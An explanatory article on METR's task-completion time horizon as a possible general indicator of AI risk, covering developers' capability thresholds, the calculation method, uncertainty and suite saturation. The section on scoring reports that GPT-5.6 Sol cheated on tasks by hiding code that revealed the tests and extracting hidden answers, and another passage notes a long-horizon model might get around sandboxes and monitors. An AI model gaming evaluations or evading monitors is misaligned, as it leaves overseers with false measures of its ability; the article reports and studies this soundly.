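# Task-completion time horizon as a general indicator of AI risk

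## What a time horizon and a capability threshold are

A task-completion time horizon measures an AI agent's capability by the length of task the agent can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time a human expert would need. The standard figures come from *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR introduced the measure in March 2025.

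Developers and governments mostly assess one kind of harm at a time, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into well-defended computers, or take over the work of AI researchers. Each kind of harm has its own tests and its own level of ability at which stronger safeguards apply. A single number that rose along with all of these dangers would make judging danger much simpler. The time horizon is an obvious candidate, partly because a lawmaker can understand "eight hours of skilled work" as easily as an engineer can.

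### Agents and their horizons

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an AI agent when someone connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools such as a command line, feeds the results back to it and lets it continue until it finishes or reaches a limit. METR tests agents on a fixed set of tasks, called the task suite, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of these tasks, METR has paid skilled people with no prior knowledge of the project to do the same work and timed them. A task's human time is how long these people take or, for some tasks, how long experts estimate they would take. The 50% horizon is the human time at which a curve fitted to the agent's results predicts that it will succeed half of the time. The 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the human time at which the curve predicts success 80%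 of the time.

A small firm might hand its bookkeeping to an AI agent. A competent temp, new to the firm, would need five minutes to find a missing invoice, an hour to reconcile a month of bank statements and two days to draw up the annual accounts. The agent finds nearly every invoice, reconciles the statements correctly about half the time and almost never produces usable accounts. Its 50% time horizon on this work is about an hour.

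An agent's time horizon doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. An eight-hour horizon means that the agent has roughly even odds of completing tasks that would take a person eight hours. People most often misread it as meaning that the agent works for eight hours, but METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running for a long time doesn't give an agent a long horizon either. If an agent solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row, METR counts that as doing a one-hour task a thousand times, because a thousand people could have divided the problems among themselves. A task counts as long only if it can't be split up this way, such as debugging a complicated system where each repair exposes a new fault.

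The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the horizon is a weaker guide to any particular job than it might seem. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded at every attempt on about a third and failed at every attempt on another third. Its results varied between attempts only on the rest. The human times are also for people new to the project. Someone who already knows the project would finish the same task faster, so eight hours on METR's scale is less than a day's output from an experienced employee.

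### From threat model to threshold

Developers start from a threat model when they set thresholds. A threat model states who or what causes a harm, by which steps and with which abilities. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the large developers, describes how to build one for cyberattacks. Analysts write down the tools, skills and resources an attack requires and which attackers they have in mind, from novices to the well-organised groups known as advanced persistent threats. They then look for the worst outcomes, often by studying past disasters such as the NotPetya malware. The result is a chain of steps, and analysts can ask whether an AI system would make a difference at each one.

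That difference is called uplift, which is how much the system raises a person's chance of completing a harmful project compared with other tools. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift. Developers choose different baselines, so the same model can show large uplift against one and less against another. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its threshold for novel weapons, suggests a baseline of a world that has only the best models of 2023.

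A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or further tests. A threshold for one kind of harm is called domain-specific. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this logic "if-then": if a model has the ability, then the developer must show that its safeguards are good enough before going further. Crossing a threshold therefore doesn't by itself forbid a release.

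OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains an example of each main type. It has two levels, High and Critical.

- **Biological:** A model is High if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat.
- **Cyber:** A model is Critical if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from nothing more than a high-level goal.
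- **Autonomy:** A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.

The last of these is about automating AI research, which is only one part of what people mean by autonomy risk. In 2025, OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into self-improvement, the ability to carry out long sequences of harmful actions without direction, and the ability to survive and replicate without human control.

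OpenAI has since applied the cyber threshold to Astra, a model then in development. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its tightened security rules and continued testing. By September 1, it had decided that Astra met the threshold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* names Astra as the first of its models to do so. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework, so the wordings above are from the April 2025 version.

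These are company rules, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, traces parts of the law in California, New York and the European Union to frameworks of this sort.

### Why a single number appeals

A general indicator is one measure of ability used to judge risk across several kinds of harm. One reason to use such a measure is that testing for each harm separately takes a lot of work. OpenAI tracks three areas of danger and watches five more. Google has four, including harmful manipulation, and runs its own evaluations for each, with outside experts where needed. New models also come out faster than they used to, which OpenAI gave as a reason to rely on tests that scale to frequent releases, with deeper checks only from time to time.

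Capability tests become less useful as models improve. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard test of hacking skill, the contestant must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. With scores rising that fast, the test will soon stop distinguishing one model from the next. A good score also doesn't settle whether a model has passed a capability threshold. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle that question.

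A time horizon looks somewhat better on these points. Its scale has no upper limit, because evaluators can in principle always add longer tasks. In practice, someone has to build those tasks and time people on them, which a main contributor to the original study, writing for METR, calls "super expensive". Once the suite exists, a new measurement involves about a thousand runs and takes at least one to two weeks. That is much less work than a full set of domain tests, but only while the existing tasks are still hard enough.

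Several threat models seem to require sustained work without a person to steer it, which is what a time horizon measures. Axios reported that OpenAI connected the jump in its cyber scores with models that could operate for longer on their own. An AI system that keeps itself running on stolen resources would have to manage a long series of dependent steps, and so would one that does the work of a research team. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is an exception, because the novice does the work, perhaps over weeks, and the model only has to answer questions well.

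Other measures could also serve as general indicators of AI risk. The oldest is the amount of computation used in training, which several laws already rely on. A newer one is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for industry-wide limits on development with perplexity as a shared metric, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Developers would agree to stop at a certain level until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that perplexity is not comparable between companies. Anthropic's models cut text into more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity per piece, so they would look closer to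 any fixed limit than OpenAI's. Time horizons avoid this problem because they are measured in human hours, which don't depend on how a model divides text. They do depend on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out an agent's full ability.

### Replace, supplement or screen

People who favour a general indicator can mean three different things by the term, and arguments about the time horizon often go wrong because the two sides are using different meanings.

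The most far-reaching proposal is to replace domain-specific thresholds with the time horizon. A developer would tie its safeguards to the horizon alone, instead of assessing risks from pathogens and software exploits separately. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all define their thresholds by domain, so this would be a major change.

A milder proposal keeps those thresholds and supplements them with the horizon, on the grounds that the same skill is more dangerous in an agent that can use it unaided for longer. OpenAI already reasons this way about a category it calls Long-range Autonomy. Strong hacking skills are a risk on their own, but a model that has them and can also pursue a long plan by itself might get around the sandboxes and monitors that OpenAI uses to track every other risk.

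The horizon could instead serve as a screening trigger, a simple general measure that, once crossed, requires the developer to run more demanding domain tests. The results of those tests would still determine what the developer has to do. Google does something similar with ordinary benchmarks. After the first full assessment of a new model, it uses general capability scores, among other evidence, to decide whether a later version has changed enough to need another. Anthropic once had a checkpoint of this type, set at software tasks of two to eight hours.

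A mistake has different consequences under each proposal. Suppose a model has a short horizon but knows a dangerous amount of virology. If the horizon has replaced all other measures, the developer releases the model without safeguards. If the horizon only supplements them, the biology test still detects the danger. If the horizon is a screen, the model skips the biology test unless another rule requires it. A false alarm adds a few weeks of evaluation under screening, but under replacement it could hold back a harmless product with safeguards it doesn't need.

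### What a general indicator has to do

Whichever role one has in mind, the indicator has to meet four conditions, though not always to the same standard.

A time horizon can serve as a capability threshold only if it can be measured precisely enough to show whether a model has crossed it. For Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. If the threshold had been eight hours, this estimate could not have shown whether the model had crossed it. METR's author is not worried by this imprecision because the study set out to estimate a trend over several years, and the exact figure for one model hardly matters for that purpose, though it does for a threshold.

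The measure must also predict performance on harmful tasks. METR's suite is mostly software work, and horizons can differ greatly between fields. For tasks that require operating a computer by sight, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. One can correct for such a gap if it is stable across models, but if it varies between models, a software horizon is weak evidence of ability in laboratory biology.

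The indicator also has to rise early enough before the danger does for someone to run tests and put safeguards in place. Developers already want this from their domain tests, which is why Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels. Anthropic went further in an amended prospectus of November 10, 2026, declaring its threshold for automated research met because of what it expected from future models, before it had observed that level in current ones. A time horizon would fail this requirement if some serious harm became possible while the number was still low, and the main worry is harm by a patient novice with a model's help.

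Finally, it must not flag much that is harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes training computation for this, and also for missing small models with harmful abilities. The Forum concludes that such a measure is at best an initial filter. Unlike training computation, the time horizon measures ability, but it could also flag many harmless models, because paying customers want long software tasks done and every leading developer is trying to lengthen its models' horizons.

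Replacement requires all four conditions to hold in every domain. A screen can be quite imprecise and still work if its designers set the trigger low. But a lower trigger also catches more harmless models, and one that catches every new release is no better than a rule to test everything.

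## How a time horizon is calculated

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's method for calculating a time horizon. METR has since replaced or changed many of the tasks but kept most of the method.

### Choosing the tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning, each with a human time of eight hours. The other 66 were single steps that take a developer between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote these short tasks to include models as weak as GPT-2, which fail at everything longer than a minute.

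One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules only from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing trading strategies 30 times faster by rewriting parts of it for a graphics processor takes eight hours. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest task that could be a worthwhile project on its own takes around an hour.

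Each task must be self-contained, so that neither a person nor an agent needs to know the history of a larger project, and a program must be able to score the result. These rules make the comparison fair and let METR score a thousand runs without a person judging each one. They also exclude much of what skilled people do, since a lot of valuable work has no automatic test of success.

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one long task, or a search through ten million words for a few facts. If it did, an evaluator could give a model a very long time horizon by stringing easy tasks together.

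### Timing people

METR times professionals who have about five years of experience on average. They work in the same computing environment as the agents while METR records their screens, and they earn bonuses for finishing and for being faster than the others. METR's own staff timed themselves on the very short tasks. The 2025 study used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. For two attempts, this is the square root of the two times multiplied together, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the human time is two hours. An ordinary average would be two and a half. The geometric mean gives less weight to one very slow person, and it suits the later steps, which use the logarithm of time.

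METR leaves failed attempts out of this average, although people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. A "four-hour task" is therefore one that took four hours for the people who completed it, and others may have tried and given up. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that accounting for the failures would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time of the best models' horizon changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

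The choice of whom to time matters even more. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long on some issues from METR's own code as the code's maintainers did. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. So the same agent would have a much shorter horizon if METR had timed maintainers.

Some tasks have no human time of this kind. METR had no usable successful attempt for 21 of the HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated how long the work would take. The RE-Bench problems have no natural end, because people were asked for the best result they could get. METR gives each one a human time of eight hours and counts an agent as successful if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

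### Running and scoring the agent

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks. Its staff use these to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as a tool that returns results in a format the model can't read. They then run the agent on the separate test suite, six times per task (the 2025 study used eight). Each run ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process. Staff then check whether that limit was high enough.

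METR counts every run as either a success or a failure. If a task is scored on a continuous scale, METR sets a pass mark at human level, usually the same target it gave the people who attempted the task. An agent that gets nine-tenths of the way to the pass mark gets no credit. This matters most on the hardest tasks, where partial progress is common and full success is rare.

Before using the results, METR looks for runs in which the agent cheated. It flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks by staff, and several human reviewers then decide which to rescore. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task forbade. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another,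 it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold, and the model's horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those runs. The right treatment isn't clear. Counting cheating as success credits the agent with tasks it never did, while counting it as failure may make the horizon too short, since an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work properly. Underestimating the horizon is the worse error for someone who wants to know how dangerous a model could be.

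### Fitting the curve

Many tasks in the suite are similar, and METR groups these into families. It gives each task a weight of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks instead of 16.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. For a task with human time *t*, the agent's probability of success *p* follows from

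logit *p* = *a* − *b* · log₂(*t*)

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. The slope, *b*, is the amount the logit falls each time the human time doubles, whether from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. The number *a* sets the curve's position along the time scale. METR's software fits each model separately, picking the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed successes and failures most probable.

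At the 50% horizon, *H*, the odds are even and the logit is zero, so log₂(*H*) = *a*/*b*. Setting the odds to 4 and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon. METR (2026) uses natural logarithms and a slope β = *b*/0.693 for the same curve in a staff note on its modelling assumptions. The 80% horizon is then *H* · (1/4)^(1/β).

The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to score tests. Examiners usually estimate a question's difficulty from the share of candidates who answer it correctly. METR instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, so the result is in hours. This only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI agents, which is generally true. In the 2025 study, the logarithm of human time explained about 83% of the variation in tasks' average success rates across models.

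### A worked example

The arithmetic is simplest when β is 1, which makes *b* about 0.69. The odds of success then equal *H*/*t*, so they halve each time the task length doubles. The 80% horizon is exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has odds of 8/2, or 4 to 1, on a two-hour task, so it succeeds 80% of the time. On a 20-hour task the odds are 8/20, or 0.4, so it succeeds about 29% of the time. It still has about a one in six chance on a task that would take a person a 40-hour week.

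A model can therefore complete some tasks that are much longer than its horizon, and anyone who picks a threshold should expect this. A success rate of one in six doesn't mean that six attempts at a task will usually be enough, because much of the variation in success is between tasks, as it was with GPT-5, and trying again helps only with tasks that the model sometimes gets right.

Real slopes are often flatter than in this example. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average *b* on the original suite at roughly 0.6. With that slope, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter.

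For Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the gap is wider still. METR's note gives it a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon was just over an hour. One reason is that the model occasionally fails at very easy tasks. Such failures would be almost impossible under a steep logistic curve, so a few of them flatten the fitted curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length.

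A model's 50% horizon can fall even when its record strictly improves. When METR's staff changed all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. If a law set its threshold on the 50% horizon alone, a developer could move its model further below the threshold by making it more reliable on very short tasks.

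This sensitivity is also why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. In the simple case above, the odds at 99% are 99 to 1, so the 99% horizon of the eight-hour model is eight hours divided by 99, or just under five minutes. With a slope of 0.6 it would be less than two and a half minutes, even though the model performs the same on eight-hour tasks. Measuring it properly would require many very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. A single broken task could also ruin the estimate, because a 99% success rate allows only one failure in a hundred. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but this is an inference from the 50% and 80% figures.

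METR also made a mistake in the fit, which it corrected on March 3, 2026. Its software had used regularization, a common statistical technique, to penalize steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. This lengthened the 50% horizon for the strongest models. The correction shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### The trend from 2019 to 2025

To find a trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's announcement date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In the revised version of their paper, the estimate is 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240. The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to under two hours for OpenAI's o3. The 80% horizon doubled at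 almost the same rate, every 204 days.

METR also tried linear and hyperbolic trends, and both fitted the data much worse. An S-shaped trend, which eventually levels off, is harder to test because its early part looks just like exponential growth. METR saw no sign of a slowdown, so it had no basis for estimating where such a trend might level off.

Part of the growth came from models getting better at recovering from their mistakes. METR's staff read samples of failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and by OpenAI's newer o1. In 12 of 31 sampled failures, the GPT-4 agent kept repeating an action that didn't work, compared with two of 32 for the o1 agent. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, perhaps because the tasks it still failed were harder.

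The trend is more certain than any single model's horizon. If a suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for AI agents, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope of the trend line hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues argued that even an error of a factor of ten would not make much difference to a forecast. This is true up to a point, since a factor of ten is about 3.3 doublings, which moves a forecast by a little under two years at the seven-month rate.

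### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, but this move accounted for only a small part of the changes in the results.

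The announcement included new estimates for 14 models. Some of them differ a good deal from the old ones.

| Model | 50% horizon, original suite | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 1.6 to 7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.9 hours | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.4 hours | 1.7 hours | 1.0 to 2.8 hours |
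| o3 | 1.6 hours | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

These figures predate the March correction, so the current values for the newest models in the table are somewhat lower. METR obtains the intervals by recalculating each horizon many times on random resamples of the task families, the tasks and the runs.

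GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by more than half on the new suite, although the model had not changed. Estimates mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the trend also became steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the original suite to 131 on Time Horizon 1.1. For models since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at 196 days, although METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A threshold in hours would therefore have to specify the suite version.

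The new suite soon became too easy for the strongest models too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months to February, already called it nearly saturated. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. At that point it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, and it doesn't promise to cover every important release. A regulator that relied on METR's public figures would therefore sometimes have none for the model in question.

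By September, METR was relying on a handful of harder tests. It had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release and used five tasks to assess it (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible.

### The November 2026 update

METR published its next task suite, TH2, on November 20, 2026, with the report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), TH2 adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended tasks that call for judgement. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take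 a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

That is about 110 days, which is between the 131 days METR found on Time Horizon 1.1 for models since 2023 and the 89 days it found for models since 2024. So the new figure probably doesn't mean that progress sped up again during 2026. The seven-month figure is longer mainly because it includes the slower years before 2023.

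Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over three in a year, while the new rate of doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by ten. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected models to reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. A model now at 40 hours needs about two more doublings to get there, which would take until mid-2027 at the new rate.

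Faster growth also shortens the warning a screening trigger can give. Suppose a developer wants to begin its domain-specific tests when a model's horizon reaches a quarter of the level it considers dangerous. At the old rate, it would have about 14 months before models reached that level. At the new rate, it would have about seven, and measuring the horizon would take up some of that time.

Only five of the 31 longest tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1 have measured human completion times, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

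## How uncertain the estimates are and where the task suites run out

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% confidence interval. If the method's assumptions hold, about 95 of every 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true value. According to METR, the intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate, but those for recent models are wider. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

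That interval reflects only the error from testing on a small number of tasks. It leaves out errors in the human times, the choice of curve and the way METR runs the agent.

### Too few tasks

METR randomly resamples its task suite many times, so that some task families appear twice and others not at all, and refits the curve to each resampled suite. The interval covers the middle 95% of the results.

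In its note on modelling choices, METR calls the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often accounting for a factor of two in each direction. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours. They also differ in subject and messiness, so the kind of task that happens to be common at a given length strongly influences the results there.

METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks whose text is public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of the five RE-Bench problems. On one of these, Claude Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because Opus 4.6 is good at optimization problems in general.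 If so, a few problems that happen to suit one model can add almost five hours to its horizon.

Only more tasks, rather than more runs on the same tasks, can make the interval much narrower. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If a system's runs on a task were independent, with the success rates that a curve like METR's predicts, they would all have the same result about 60% of the time, mostly on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for the system. In the data, they all had the same result 83% of the time. A system that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so the second run adds little information.

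There is some evidence that the intervals are about the right width for this kind of error. METR reported that when it moved to Time Horizon 1.1, the new estimates generally fell inside the old intervals. This is a weak test, though, because the two suites share most of their tasks.

### Errors in the human times

METR's calculation treats every human completion time as exact. Nguyen and Fithian note that for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, the human time is an expert's estimate because METR had no usable measurement. The measured times are also uncertain, because few people attempted each task and people differ in how long they take.

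METR estimated how large the errors in task length are from tasks that several people had completed and from tasks with both an expert estimate and a measured time. About 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging four successful attempts lowers the first factor to about 1.6 if the errors are independent.

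In a reanalysis published on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty in the horizon estimates. The confidence intervals became only 14% wider, because errors on individual tasks mostly cancel out. But if every human time were off in the same direction by as much as one person typically differs from another, the errors wouldn't cancel, and the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. Such shared errors are plausible. METR times skilled professionals but acknowledges that top engineers, such as the staff of AI companies, would be faster. Using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would lengthen the human times by about 25%.

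Random errors can also push the longest horizons up. Suppose the longest task on a list has an estimated length of 25 hours. It is probably at the top partly because someone overestimated it, so its true length is more likely to be below 25 hours than above. METR tried to correct for this in two ways. It counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%. It also added more random error to the human times, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested a reduction of about 30% for the strongest models, but METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

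Leaving out failed human attempts has the opposite effect, because it makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler's correction raises horizons by the 28% to 47% already mentioned. METR left the failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so the full correction is probably too large. The two biases are similar in size and may partly cancel.

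METR's stronger participants may also have done the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short relative to the easy ones. Unlike the other errors in the human times, this one could change the doubling time as well as the horizons. ErnestScribbler could not test this possibility and has asked METR for the data needed to do so.

### The curve and the test conditions

The choice of curve matters most for the strongest models, because they fail few of the tasks that would show where the curve falls. METR tried about ten alternatives. Reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to a factor of two.

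METR also compared how well the curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and it puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at a little over eight hours instead of 12. Also removing the public tasks and applying the noise correction lowers the estimate to 5 hours 36 minutes. That is still just inside the published interval, and METR concludes that reasonable choices generally stay inside it. But nearly all the alternatives METR tried lowered the 50% horizon, so judging by the statistics alone, 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low.

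Test conditions mostly make the estimates too low. If the scaffold suits the model badly, or the limit on how much text it may process is too tight, the model fails tasks it could have done. METR checks for both problems, but its list of the main uncertainties doesn't include the size of either. The interval doesn't account for these problems or for decisions about cheating, which heavily affected GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon.

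A regulator therefore can't treat the published interval as the full range of possible values. The regulator also can't easily correct the estimate, because the statistical adjustments mostly shorten the horizon, while better elicitation would lengthen it.

### Equal multiples are not equal gains

METR's method assumes that a task becomes harder for an AI agent by the same amount every time its human time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by replacing the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible one. In their simpler model, a system's probability of success *p* on a task with human time *t* follows from

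logit *p* = α − β · *f*(log₂ *t*)

Here α is the system's ability, β is a slope shared by all systems, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. The function *f* is a spline, a smooth curve made of simple pieces, which can bend to fit the data but cannot decrease. A second model uses item response theory more fully. It gives each task its own difficulty, which can be above or below what *f* predicts, and accounts for similarity between tasks in the same family and between runs on the same task.

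They fitted both new models on four-fifths of the task families and predicted the results on the rest, rotating until every family had been left out once. Both models scored better on all 12 measures of accuracy than the shared-slope curve that had done best in METR's own tests. For most individual systems the improvement was too small to be sure of, so the case for the new models depends on the pooled results.

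The fitted *f* is close to a straight line except between two and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. In that range, the longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than the shorter ones, although they take people up to 15 times as long. A slight improvement can therefore take a system from failing most of these tasks to passing most of them, which raises its horizon from about three minutes to about 30. The next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours, looks the same size on METR's chart but requires a much larger improvement.

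This has little effect on the figures for current models, and all the curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems. The estimates changed most for systems with horizons of two to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4, and some of those estimates moved outside METR's original confidence intervals.

The finding matters more for horizons that nobody has measured yet. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. If there were another flat stretch, a small improvement would carry models past a 100-hour threshold and cause a false alarm. A steep stretch would be worse for safety, because a model could become much more capable while its horizon barely rose.

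Nguyen and Fithian also compared METR's horizons with α, their direct estimate of each system's ability. After rescaling, the two were almost identical (R² = 0.996), and METR's horizons were closer to α than to Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons. So METR's numbers seem to measure general ability on the suite very well, even where the hours themselves are wrong. That makes them good enough for ranking models, but less helpful to a lawmaker who chose eight hours because of what a skilled person could do in that time.

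### Where a suite runs out

An evaluator can find a model's 50% horizon only if the suite contains enough tasks that the model fails. The suite ceiling is the horizon above which too few such tasks remain to tell models apart. Opus 4.6 was close to this ceiling. The data Cotra used contained 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

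This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so lopsided. Plenty of shorter tasks limit how low the horizon could be, but the upper end depends on a few failures. When an imaginary suite happens to leave out several of those failures, the fitted curve falls very slowly and reaches 50% far beyond the longest task. The upper end of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task in the suite. It reflects the lack of long tasks and is hardly evidence that the model could do 66 hours of work.

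One way to estimate the highest time horizon a suite can measure is to score a hypothetical composite agent that gets credit for every task any tested model has solved. The composite's horizon is roughly the highest value the suite can give until a model solves a task that none has solved before, so the suite can't set a meaningful upper limit on the horizon of a real model that comes near it. By February 2026, a composite agent would have solved at least the 14 long tasks that Opus 4.6 solved, leaving at most five of the 19 to limit its estimated horizon.

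In May 2026, METR put the limit of its task suite at 16 hours, just over three months after releasing it. Above that limit, models with true horizons of 30 and 300 hours might get similar results, or the 30-hour model might even score higher.

On January 14, 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra's median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Seven weeks later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra guessed more than 100 hours. Cotra didn't take that model's 12-hour estimate literally and relied more on the number of long tasks solved, and on reports of agents completing projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as a C compiler. METR's new suite in November gave a figure of about one working week, which is between the two guesses but isn't strictly comparable.

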